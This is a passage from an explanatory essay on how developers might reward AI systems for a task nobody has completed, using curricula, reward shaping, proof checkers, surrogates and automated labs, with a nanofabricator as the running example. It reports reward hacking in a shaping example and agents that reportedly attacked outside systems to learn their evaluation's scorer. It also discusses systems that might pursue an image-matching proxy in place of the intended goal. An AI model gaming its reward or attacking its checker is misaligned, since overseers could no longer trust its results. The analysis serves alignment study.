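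In one family of puzzles, the goal is to build a factory that accepts any tape containing a given colour sequence. A model with four billion parameters solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning made no progress when it rewarded only factories that passed every test.

Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of tests that a factory passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than one factory in 10,000 passing every test. A factory can earn much partial credit without solving the puzzle. For instance, one that accepts every robot passes all the tests where accepting is correct.

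After a warm-up with partial credit, Sun and colleagues switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1 per cent of attempts succeeded. Then the rate rose abruptly, and the final model solved nearly all the test puzzles. Each training step included 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 0.5 per cent would give about four successes to learn from. Under the update formula, each success makes the next one more likely, which helps explain the long wait and sudden rise.

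A curriculum experiment in the same study supports the lesson of the star graphs. After some basic puzzles, one copy of the model practised recognising colour patterns, and another practised reading the tape as a binary number and comparing it with a threshold. The two kinds of puzzle had been about equally hard for other models. When both copies moved on to the original family of puzzles, the copy that had practised patterns mastered it and the other made little progress. The original puzzles involve looking for a sequence, which is much more like matching a pattern than doing arithmetic.

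Partial credit has limits too. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the share of passed tests rose a little and then levelled off. No factory ever passed every test, so switching to the strict reward would not have helped.

### Setting the difficulty

A developer who has suitable tasks can calculate which ones will provide a signal. In GRPO, a group of G attempts is informative only if some succeed and others fail. With success probability p, the chance of this is

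1 − (1−p)^G − p^G,

which is highest at p = 1/2. For groups of eight, it is over 99 per cent at p = 1/2 and falls to about 8 per cent when p reaches 0.99. As the model improves, the best tasks to train on therefore become harder.

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018) automated this adjustment in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach any point in a U-shaped maze, with a reward only for arriving. A second network generated destinations that the robot currently reached between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. The first destinations came from places the untrained robot happened to visit, and later ones were further into the maze as it learned. A third of the destinations in each round were old ones, so that the robot would not lose the ability to reach them.

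The method learned faster than choosing destinations at random, because most random destinations were too far away to produce any reward. It assumes that a robot that can reach one place will occasionally reach nearby places. That is reasonable in a maze, where an unbroken path connects the easy destinations to the hard ones. Nobody knows whether a similar series of small steps exists between a working microscope and a working nanofabricator.

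*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* applies the idea to mathematics. The researchers sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed for its first success. They then chose 20 to 43 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve, had a teacher model write solutions, and trained the model on those solutions. Next, they ran ordinary reinforcement learning on a range of problems that included the hardest. They repeated the procedure three times.

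Across five models and three sets of test problems, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. For one model, the number of training problems it could not solve in 256 attempts fell from 113 to 45, out of 1,948.

This is good evidence that training can extend what a model solves in practice, but the teacher supplied part of what the model lacked. The researchers did not report results for the same curriculum without a teacher, so it is hard to tell how much the curriculum and the teacher each contributed. For a first nanofabricator, the method has the same drawback as distillation, although a teacher might help with the early stages.

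### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Adding rewards for progress, known as reward shaping, can change what the system learns to do. Suppose a system has to place four atoms correctly, one per move, and earns a reward of 1 for finishing. To help it along, the developer adds a bonus of 1 for every correct placement. Let each later move count for 0.9 times as much as the one before. If the system finishes in four moves, it earns

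1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 × 2 ≈ 4.2.

The agent can place one atom, remove it, and place it again forever, collecting the bonus on every second move for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3. The best policy under the new reward never finishes the product.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to avoid this. The developer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which says how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

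F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount, 0.9 in the example. Let the potential be the number of atoms correctly in place. Placing the first atom earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Removing it on the next move earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which counts for −0.9 after discounting. The loop earns exactly nothing.

The same cancellation happens over any series of moves. When the discounted extra rewards are added up, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

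γ^T Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

after T moves. If the developer sets the potential to zero at the end of the task, only the starting potential remains, and it is the same for every policy. The extra reward therefore cannot change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of extra reward, if it depends only on the moves, may make a worse policy look best unless the developer knows more about the environment.

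The theorem guarantees that adding a potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but it doesn't provide a way to find a useful one, and a poor potential steers early training away from that policy. For a nanofabricator, an obvious potential is the number of working components, which would miss parts that jam in combination, like the bearing in the design with forty choices. Sun and colleagues instead dealt with this risk by removing partial credit once it was no longer needed. This also restores the original goal, provided that complete solutions have started to appear by then.

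### Progress that leads away from the goal

A natural-looking measure of progress can produce the wrong behavior. In experiments by Florensa and colleagues, some robots received a penalty at every step in proportion to their distance from the destination. They learned to stand still, apparently because early attempts to move tended to increase the penalty. The same kind of reward worked perfectly in a simpler task where the best route was a straight line.

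*Abandoning Objectives* (2011), by the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, argues that rewarding progress toward a goal can prevent a learner from reaching it. Suppose that a maze has a dead end close to its exit. A robot rewarded for getting near the exit will get stuck in the dead end, because leaving it means first moving away from the exit. Lehman and Stanley proposed novelty search, which ignores the exit and rewards the robot for ending up somewhere new. In their harder maze, novelty search found the exit far more reliably than rewarding closeness did.

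Novelty search suits a maze because a maze has a limited number of places to end up. Atoms can form a practically unlimited number of new but useless arrangements, so rewarding novelty alone would be a poor way to reach a nanofabricator. The more modest lesson is to reward several kinds of achievement, in case the obvious one leads to a dead end.

An experiment on digital evolution gives this some support. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) let small computer programs copy themselves, with occasional random errors, and compete for processing time. Programs that performed certain logic functions ran faster. The hardest function, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The speed-up doubled with each additional basic operation a function required, from a factor of 2 for the simplest functions to 32 for EQU.

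The original program could copy itself but could not perform any of the functions. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations (46 per cent), always after several simpler functions had appeared. The researchers then withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, in 36 combinations. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations (34 per cent), and at least once under every combination. Lenski and colleagues conclude that complex functions evolve by building on simpler ones, provided that selection favours those too, but that no particular intermediate stage is essential.

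Progress toward EQU sometimes depended on harmful mutations. In one population traced in detail, the mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. In two other populations, EQU also depended on a harmful mutation immediately before it. A training method that discarded every change that lowered fitness would have missed these routes.

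The intermediate rewards did not have to be exactly right, which is encouraging for anyone designing a curriculum. But the researchers knew that all the functions could be built from the same basic operation, and that the simpler ones were likely to be useful for EQU. Nobody knows as much about the components of a nanofabricator.

### Making the easier tasks automatically

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs, generates a curriculum around a single problem. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues first trained it on a collection of problems in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step of a proof (*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). According to Nature Asia (2025), the collection contained 80 million statements, which software had translated from ordinary mathematics.

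For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps learning after it has seen the question. It generates millions of related variants, tries to prove them, and trains on the results. If the problem concerns all whole numbers, for example, a variant might concern only even ones. A proof of the variant may contain an idea needed to prove the original. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a result that Nature Asia describes as equivalent to a silver medallist's score.

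This approach needs an exact statement of the problem that software can vary and a fast, reliable way to check millions of attempts. It doesn't need a solution to the original problem, and nobody has to select the easier tasks by hand. A developer could also generate variants of a nanofabricator design, such as a smaller machine or one that makes a single product, but they wouldn't help without a reliable way to score them.

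### A curriculum for a nanofabricator

The sketch below shows one possible route, starting from what laboratories could do in 2026. A project that began with engineered proteins would need different early steps.

| Step | Task | Possible score | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put one molecule in a chosen place | Its position in a microscope image | Done, with reinforcement learning |
| 2 | Form one chosen bond | Whether the atoms stay in place | Done, with success rates of 84 to 97 per cent in one series |
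| 3 | Build a pattern and repair mistakes | Share of atoms in the right place | Partly done, with an 18-atom pattern and one removal of a stray atom |
| 4 | Build a solid part of a thousand atoms | Share of correct atoms, stiffness | **No example, and no established way to score the inside** |
| 5 | Build a part that moves, such as a bearing | Friction and wear | **No example to check a simulated score against** |
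| 6 | Build an arm that places atoms without a microscope | Placement error | **No known series of simpler arms leading to it** |
| 7 | Combine arms with supply, control and error correction | Unknown | **No known task or score for a half-finished system** |
| 8 | Make products to order | Number of misplaced atoms, range of products | Score easy to state, but every early attempt would probably fail |

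Reinforcement learning suits the early steps, and step 8 has a clear score. The steps in between are the problem, because someone would have to decide what counts as progress without having seen a working machine.

The early tasks may also teach shortcuts, as the graphs with two branches did. A system trained on single bonds could learn to depend on taking an image after every move, or on working at four degrees above absolute zero. Both habits would earn full reward at step 2 but might be useless at step 6. Prakash and Buvanesh found out which of their mixtures had failed by testing the model on hard graphs. The developers of a nanofabricator could test only on the next step they know how to score, so a bad habit might stay hidden for years.

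Time is another obstacle. The 450 steps before the breakthrough in the Manufactoria experiment amounted to about 346,000 attempts. At one minute each, roughly the time of a single move in the Oak Ridge experiment, these would take 240 days. At one month each, they would take almost 29,000 years. The Oak Ridge system learned with only about 900 operations, but even 900 attempts at a month each would take 75 years. The later tasks in the series would have to rely heavily on simulation or on skills learned elsewhere.

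### Do intermediate successes lead all the way?

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used nanotechnology to argue that training on easy tasks cannot be avoided. He wrote that a million training runs that fail to build nanotechnology would be too expensive, so a system that could build it would have to learn on cheaper, safer tasks and then generalise a long way from them, which he considered dangerous.

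Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied the same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He expected early AI systems to train on smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine those abilities to carry out large technical projects, in collaborations that at first include many people. On this view, a project passes through many intermediate successes, so no system has to go straight from toy problems to building a nanofabricator.

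The sketch partly supports him. Steps 1 to 3 are real intermediate successes that people can recognise and reward, and researchers reached them without a working nanofabricator to copy. Sun and colleagues also provide some evidence that a model can combine skills it learned separately. They trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls, using separate problems for features such as gravity, moving boxes and several balls. It succeeded 60 to 70 per cent of the time on combinations it had not practised, up from almost never before training.

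The same model did much worse when the new problems required more than combination. Its success rate fell to single digits on the hardest versions of familiar problems and stayed near zero on problems with qualitatively new behaviour, such as a ball that repeats its path exactly. Steps 4 to 7 may well contain problems of the second kind. Sun and colleagues attribute the good results to how pieces of simulation code fit together, and nobody knows whether molecular components will fit together as easily.

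Christiano's reply is stronger if the small tasks involve doing research rather than building parts of the machine. An AI system could learn to predict the result of an experiment, find an error in a simulation, or propose a measurement that distinguishes two explanations. Each of these tasks has an answer within days or weeks, and the skills would be useful at every step of the sketch. Researchers could work out a score for step 5 after building and measuring some parts at step 4. They would add to the curriculum as the project progressed, which is closer to how people have developed other machines.

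A series of easier tasks gives developers something to reward even when nobody has an example of the hard one. People still have to decide at each stage which results count as progress, and the harmful mutations before EQU show how easily a useful step can look like a failure. Yudkowsky's concern about danger also remains, since a system could learn the skills from small tasks without acquiring the goal its developers intended. A developer could write the first three steps of the curriculum now, but the later ones would have to wait for new measurements or for a score that does not depend on having built the part.

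## Replacing examples with a checker: proofs, simulations and experiments

Developers can reward attempts at a task that nobody has completed if they have a checker, a procedure that determines whether a result is good without an example of a good one. The checker then defines what counts as success. For example, someone who doesn't know which two whole numbers multiply to give 8,051 can still confirm that 83 and 97 do by multiplying them.

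A checker does not make success more likely, so even a perfect one can't get training started on a task where every attempt fails. Checkers also vary considerably in cost, speed and the mistakes they make.

| | Proof checker | Simulation or surrogate | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Whether an argument proves a formal statement | What a model predicts about a design | What a physical sample does |
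| Time per attempt | Often seconds or minutes | Milliseconds to weeks | Minutes to months |
| Main cost | Writing the proof in full detail | Computing | Materials, instruments and staff |
| Typical error | A valid proof of the wrong statement | A high score for a design unlike any in the data | A noisy or misread measurement |

Errors do more damage when success is rare. Let p be the success probability, a the share of bad attempts that the checker accepts, and b the share of good attempts that it rejects. Among the attempts that earn a reward, the share that deserve it is

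p(1−b) / [p(1−b) + (1−p)a].

Suppose a checker accepts every good design and one in a thousand bad ones. If a tenth of all designs are good, about 99 per cent of the rewards go to good designs. If only one in a million is good, that share falls to about 0.1 per cent, and training mostly reinforces mistakes. A checker that works well on a familiar task may therefore be useless for a first nanofabricator, where good designs may be much rarer.

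### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics has the most reliable checkers. An open problem has no known solution, but a computer can check any proposed proof written in Lean, the formal language AlphaProof uses.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used this fact to build a test from unsolved problems (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, picked 68 that he considered both difficult and significant. All were open in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean.

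In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the checker takes a trusted statement of the problem and the model's submission, and compiles each in an isolated environment. It accepts the submission only if it proves exactly the same statement, uses only permitted axioms, and passes a second run through Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each logical step. Epoch doesn't have to trust the model, but it still has to trust the kernel, the checker and the isolation.

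Five models each attempted every problem once, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. It disproved one conjecture with a counterexample, for $218, and proved another for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and the number of problems it had solved at least once rose to five. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, with most of the money spent on failed attempts.

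The most useful of these problems for training would be the one that Astra solved in two of four attempts. The 63 that it never solved would provide no signal. But Astra attempted most of those only two to five times, and five failures in a row are compatible with a success probability as high as 45 per cent.

Requiring the proof in Lean can make success rarer. An OpenAI model earlier settled another Erdős problem, on distances between points, in 18 pages of ordinary mathematics. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that the paper could cite. A model might therefore find a correct argument but earn no reward because it can't write the argument in Lean.

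By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI. That figure includes solutions found anywhere, with any budget, so it isn't comparable with Astra's two. Many of the solutions came from a single large release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. They came from a model it had not released. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that a result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

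About 42 per cent of the manuscripts' main results came with a Lean proof, which software can check, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The others had only a written argument, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of these might contain errors.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, lists all three among the manuscripts without Lean proofs. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that the company revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the work to be correct or repairable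 but was concerned about the results that no computer had checked.

The model's success probability, p, can't be calculated from the release. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and 372 is about 9 per cent of that. But the company published only the results it judged significant, and some of those may be wrong. Sutherland asked it to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help others estimate p.

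### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A Lean check shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to decide whether that statement is the one they care about, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out when OpenAI released ten earlier results with Lean proofs. Scientific American reported that two of the ten used ideas from recent papers without proper citation, which Lean cannot detect because it does not assess novelty or credit.

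The written proof and the Lean proof can also differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a flawed proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for x ≥ −1,

and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The flawed proof factorised the expression as (x−1)(x+1)², when the correct factorisation is (x−1)²(x+1). The chatbot quietly used the correct one. Lean accepted the result, though this did nothing to make the original argument right.

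Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in a much bigger case. In September, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. At one point the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result uses five and is therefore weaker. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean check gives no assurance that the written proof is right, though they do not claim that the proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen believes that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

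In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists, which is part of another famous problem. The dispute is over whether it proved the right statement. The physicist and blogger Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) that the Lean code establishes only a weak form of existence. The problem's official description excludes this form unless the solver also proves further properties of the theory. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* Woit adds that the committee of physicists reviewing the work mainly checked that the Lean code matched the written claims. That check can't show whether the claims answer the original question. Woit is a severe critic of the whole release, but anyone can check his objection about the weak form of existence against the official description.

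These disputes arose in a field where people have written exact problem statements for centuries. Nobody has a formal statement of "a working nanofabricator". A developer could write one within a mathematical model of atoms and ask for a proof that a design satisfies it, but even a perfect proof would show only that the machine works in the model.

### Why optimisation finds a surrogate's errors

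Engineers often replace a slow or expensive test with a surrogate, a model fitted to past measurements that predicts how good an untested design is. They then search for the design with the highest predicted score. When they can't make new measurements during the search, researchers call the method offline model-based optimisation.

Let f(y) be the true quality of design y and e(y) the surrogate's error, so that the predicted score is

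s(y) = f(y) + e(y).

The search selects designs with a high predicted score s, which can come from high true quality f or a high error e. So even if the errors average zero over all designs, they average above zero among the winners. Suppose true quality and error are independent and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best predicted score among a million designs is then about 6.9, but on average only half of it is true quality.

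Designs unlike anything in the data make this much worse. Suppose a search covers a million familiar designs, whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and a thousand strange ones, whose true quality is zero. The surrogate's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the familiar designs and 3 on the strange ones. The highest-scoring familiar design scores about 5.4, of which about 4.3 is real. The highest-scoring strange design scores about 9.7, so the search almost always picks a worthless design, even if the system doesn't intend any deception.

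Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues looked for this effect in drug design in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (2019). They split measurements of how molecules act on certain proteins into two halves and trained one predictor on each. They then generated molecules to score highly on the first predictor and checked them with the second. The first score rose much further than the second. Both predictors were meant to measure the same thing, so part of the first score's gain evidently came from quirks of that predictor.

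In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) instead traced the gap to poor predictors, which already disagreed before any optimisation. They showed that the gap could disappear with better predictors. This helps where enough data exist to train a good predictor. However, neither study measured the generated molecules in a laboratory, and two predictors trained on similar data may share an error that comparing them would not reveal.

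A developer can also train the surrogate to give unfamiliar designs more conservative scores. In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021), Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues repeatedly searched for designs that their surrogate scored highly, then trained it to lower those scores relative to the scores of designs in the data. This counters the overestimates that a search would exploit, and the method did well on a range of design tasks. But it also keeps the search close to designs that somebody has measured, which is a serious limitation for a nanofabricator because any complete design would be far from all the existing data.

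### Proteins, where surrogates work well

Protein design shows how useful a good surrogate can be. Programs such as AlphaFold 2 predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, so designers can search for a sequence that the program predicts will fold and attach to a chosen target. They can then make the protein in a laboratory and measure whether it does.

Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind in *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*. It starts with a random protein sequence and repeatedly changes it so that AlphaFold 2 predicts better binding to the target. Because this search could exploit the predictor's errors, the system filters the finished designs with a different version of AlphaFold 2 that the search did not use, and with separate calculations of physical energy. In the laboratory, between 10 and 100 per cent of the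 designs tested for a given target bound to it.

Antibodies are harder to design. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) is the company Chai Discovery's report on its own product. The company reported that 16 per cent of its designs attached to their targets. It tried up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets and found at least one success for half of them. If every design had the same 16 per cent chance, 20 tries would produce a success for 97 per cent of targets. The chance of success must therefore vary greatly between targets, so the average is a poor guide to a new and difficult one.

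Both systems depended on a large supply of examples. AlphaFold 2 learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that researchers had measured over decades, nearly all of them from proteins that had already evolved to fold. The designers didn't need an example of a protein that bound to their particular target, but they had many examples of proteins binding to other molecules. Binding to a target is also a simpler task than running a factory. No similar collection of measurements exists for the hard, diamond-like parts that Drexler proposed.

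### What atomic simulation can establish

A developer can also calculate a design's behaviour from the laws of physics instead of fitting a score to old data. The equations that govern electrons and atomic nuclei are well known, but computers can solve them accurately only for small systems, so chemists use approximations. The most common, density functional theory, works with the density of the electrons instead of tracking them all together. It can handle hundreds and sometimes thousands of atoms. For larger structures, researchers replace the electrons with simple formulas for the forces between atoms.

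These methods can establish a lot about individual parts. They can show that a proposed arrangement of atoms would fall apart, estimate the energy a reaction needs, or show that a small bearing turns smoothly for a few billionths of a second. Rejecting bad designs this way is useful even if the calculations can't prove that the remaining ones work.

The calculations become less reliable where small energy differences matter. The rate of a reaction driven by heat is roughly proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, kT is about 0.026 electronvolts. An error of 0.1 electronvolts in the barrier, which is not unusual for density functional theory, therefore changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 50. If a tool can form either the right bond or a wrong one, an error of that size may reverse the prediction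 of which forms.

Simulations can also take too long. A simulation of moving atoms usually advances about a femtosecond (10^−15 seconds) per step, so simulating one second of a machine's operation takes about 10^15 steps, or about 32,000 years at a thousand steps a second. Researchers can shorten the calculation by simulating a part in detail once and then treating it as a simple component, as engineers do with transistors. But then they have to assume that the simplified component doesn't leave out any important interactions between parts.

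Rare faults are especially difficult to detect. A nanofabricator that misplaces one atom in a million might be excellent or useless, depending on whether it can correct the mistake. A simulation would have to cover about a million placements to show one such fault directly. It would also miss any fault caused by something the programmers left out, such as a stray water molecule or a slight vibration in the apparatus.

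Simulating a stable design also doesn't show how to build it. Cowie and colleagues could at least compare their simulated images with a real microscope image. A developer who relied on simulation alone to design a complete nanofabricator would have no measurement to show whether the calculations covered the right things, even if the design passed all of them.

### Laboratories as a source of reward

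An experiment avoids many of these problems because the reward depends on what happens to a sample. Automated laboratories now run enough experiments for an AI system to learn from them. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, described a system in which GPT-5 proposed recipes for producing a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's robots tested more than 36,000 recipes over six rounds, and GPT-5 used the results of each round to plan the next. The best recipe produced the protein at a cost about 40 per cent below the previous record.

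The arrangement suited the task because a robot could mix the liquids in every recipe and the laboratory could measure the amount of protein directly. Researchers also already had recipes that worked, so the experiments improved on an example and did not have to produce the first one.

An automated laboratory's analysis of its results can still be wrong. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) first reported that a robotic laboratory for making inorganic powders had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The laboratory identified its products automatically from their X-ray scattering patterns.

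Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined those patterns in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. The predictions had assumed that each element occupied its own fixed positions in the crystal. In many real compounds, different elements share positions at random, and the automated analysis had apparently mistaken known compounds of this kind for new ones. Training an AI with that analysis as the reward would have reinforced the same mistake.

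### How many attempts a project can afford

A checker's speed determines whether a project can use it for training. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the project needs about 3/p attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The table below assumes a surrogate that scores a million designs a day, a laboratory that runs a thousand experiments a day, and a workshop that finishes one prototype a month.

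| Success probability | Attempts needed | Surrogate | Automated laboratory | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 3 seconds | 43 minutes | 2.5 years |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4 minutes | 3 days | 250 years |
| One in a million | 3 million | 3 days | 8 years | 250,000 years |
| 2^−40 | 3.3 trillion | 9,000 years | 9 million years | 270 billion years |

These are only the times to the first success, when training can begin to raise p. No checker is fast enough for the last row, the machine with forty choices. Such a project needs a better starting policy, a curriculum or a way to check parts separately.

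Developers can combine checkers to save time. Suppose one design in a million works, and a simulation accepts every good design and one bad design in a thousand. About one in a thousand of the accepted designs then works. The laboratory needs about 3,000 experiments instead of three million, which cuts laboratory time from eight years to three days. Running the simulation on all three million designs also takes three days.

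This calculation depends on the simulation's error rate staying at one in a thousand. If training rewards designs for passing the simulation, it will find more and more bad designs that pass, and the laboratory will receive mostly those. The developer therefore has to keep testing a sample of the accepted designs and use the failures to correct the simulation. Each correction takes laboratory time, and for a complete nanofabricator it might use up a prototype.

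### Faulty tests

Checkers can be wrong even in software, where tests are quick and easy to run and are written by people who already have a working answer. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used collection of 500 programming problems from real projects, and a model's solution counts as correct if it passes the problem's tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. It found that at least 59.4 per cent had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

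That is at least 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the whole collection. The rate among the other 362 may well be lower, because the audited problems were not a random sample and a problem with a bad test is more likely to look difficult. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which makes a high score less informative too.

A test that rejects correct work gives it zero reward. In training, this may conceal a system's ability to do the task, or teach it to satisfy some accidental detail of the test. Comparing SWE-bench's tests with solutions known to work could reveal such faults. Nanofabricators have no known solution to compare with, so a false rejection of the first working design might look exactly like another failure.

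A checker also has to withstand attacks by the system it is checking. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents had attacked an outside company's systems, apparently in large part to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked. To guard against this sort of problem, Epoch AI gives a model's submission no network access and checks it in a separate environment. A physical laboratory is harder to seal off, because an agent that controls the instruments may also be able to affect the readings.

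### Could someone design a nanomachine without much experiment?

Writers on AI risk have long disputed how many experiments an AI would need to build a nanofabricator, because one that needed very few could build it before anyone noticed. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a 2023 essay, argues that even an AI far more intelligent than people would need a great many. It accepts that such an AI could learn more than people do from the same data, but argues that the AI could not learn facts about nanomachines that no existing data contain.

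The essay contrasts nanomachines with electronics. An experienced engineer can design a complex circuit board that works the first time because manufacturers have already tested every chip and the chips behave predictably. Nanomachines have no such stock of tested parts. According to the essay, physicists know the relevant laws, but nobody can use them to calculate how a large system will behave. An AI would therefore need good laboratories, a series of prototypes and detailed reports of how each one failed.

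Yudkowsky replied that similar reasoning would have failed badly in the past. He recalled people telling him in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold. AlphaFold 2, which is nothing like a superintelligence, later did this for many natural proteins. He added that designing proteins is easier than predicting how given ones fold, because a designer can choose proteins whose folding is especially predictable.

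This is a strong reply to the claim that molecules are too complicated to predict, but a weaker argument that experiments are unnecessary, because AlphaFold 2 learned from a huge collection of past experiments. Another commenter noted that AlphaFold 2 still has low confidence in parts of some proteins, and that small errors would accumulate in a machine that had to work the first time. The protein designs tested in 2025 fit both views. Many worked without further adjustment, which would have surprised most people in 2008, but many failed, and researchers could identify the failures only by testing the designs in the laboratory.

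Whether errors accumulate depends on the design. Suppose a machine relies on 1,000 independent predictions, each with a 99 per cent chance of being right. If all of them must be right, the machine has about a 0.004 per cent chance of working. If the designer provides two independent ways of doing each job, and only one has to work, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. Defenders of Yudkowsky's view make essentially this point when they say an AI could build in safety margins, backups and ways to correct itself.

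That calculation depends mainly on the assumption that the ways of doing a job are independent. If both rely on the same approximation in the same simulation, they may fail together, and the second adds very little. An AI could reduce this risk by comparing a simulation that takes little compute with a more accurate one, or by testing its predictions against published measurements. The essay's critics suggest both, but neither would reveal an effect that appears only when unfamiliar parts work together.

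Drexler's position lies somewhere between the two sides. In a passage one commenter quotes from his book *Radical Abundance*, he observes that engineers built bridges long before they could calculate the stresses in them, so a design can succeed with incomplete knowledge. But he also points out that engineers don't calculate the strength of a particular steel from physical law; they look it up in a table or pull a sample until it breaks.

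The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the scientific literature already contains the measurements needed for a nanofabricator. Most of the measurements needed for proteins already existed, but the 2026 literature on mechanosynthesis contained a few reactions at very low temperatures and no moving part built atom by atom. An AI might extract far more from these results than people have, but a developer who has to choose a checker now can't rely on that. The developer would do better to spend early laboratory time measuring individual parts, so that later designs could use components with known behaviour, as circuit boards do.

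## Whether a goal learned on easy tasks carries over to the hard one

A developer who measures parts one at a time, or trains a system on the early steps of a curriculum, gathers plenty of reward data about small tasks but none about the complete machine. When the task changes to building a nanofabricator, the system must keep skills such as predicting how a tool molecule behaves near a surface, and it must still pursue the goal its designers intended.

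A loss of skill is easy to notice, because the system breaks its tools or produces nothing. If the skill carries over but the goal doesn't, the system may competently pursue a different goal for a long time before anyone notices.

### Many objectives fit the same data

Suppose a developer trains a system to place single atoms and rewards it whenever a microscope image shows the atom in the planned position. Thousands of successes would fit the objectives "put atoms in their planned positions" and "make the image match the plan" equally well. Both objectives lead to the same actions on single atoms, so more data of this kind can't show which one the system has learned. They lead to different actions for an atom deep inside a solid part, because the microscope can't image it there.

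Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much a developer could learn about a reward from unlimited data. They treat a source of data as a function f, which turns the true reward R into whatever the learner observes, such as an expert's behaviour. The learner may settle on any reward R′ for which f(R′) = f(R). A second function, g, stands for what the developer wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy. The data are good enough if

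f(R′) = f(R) implies g(R′) = g(R).

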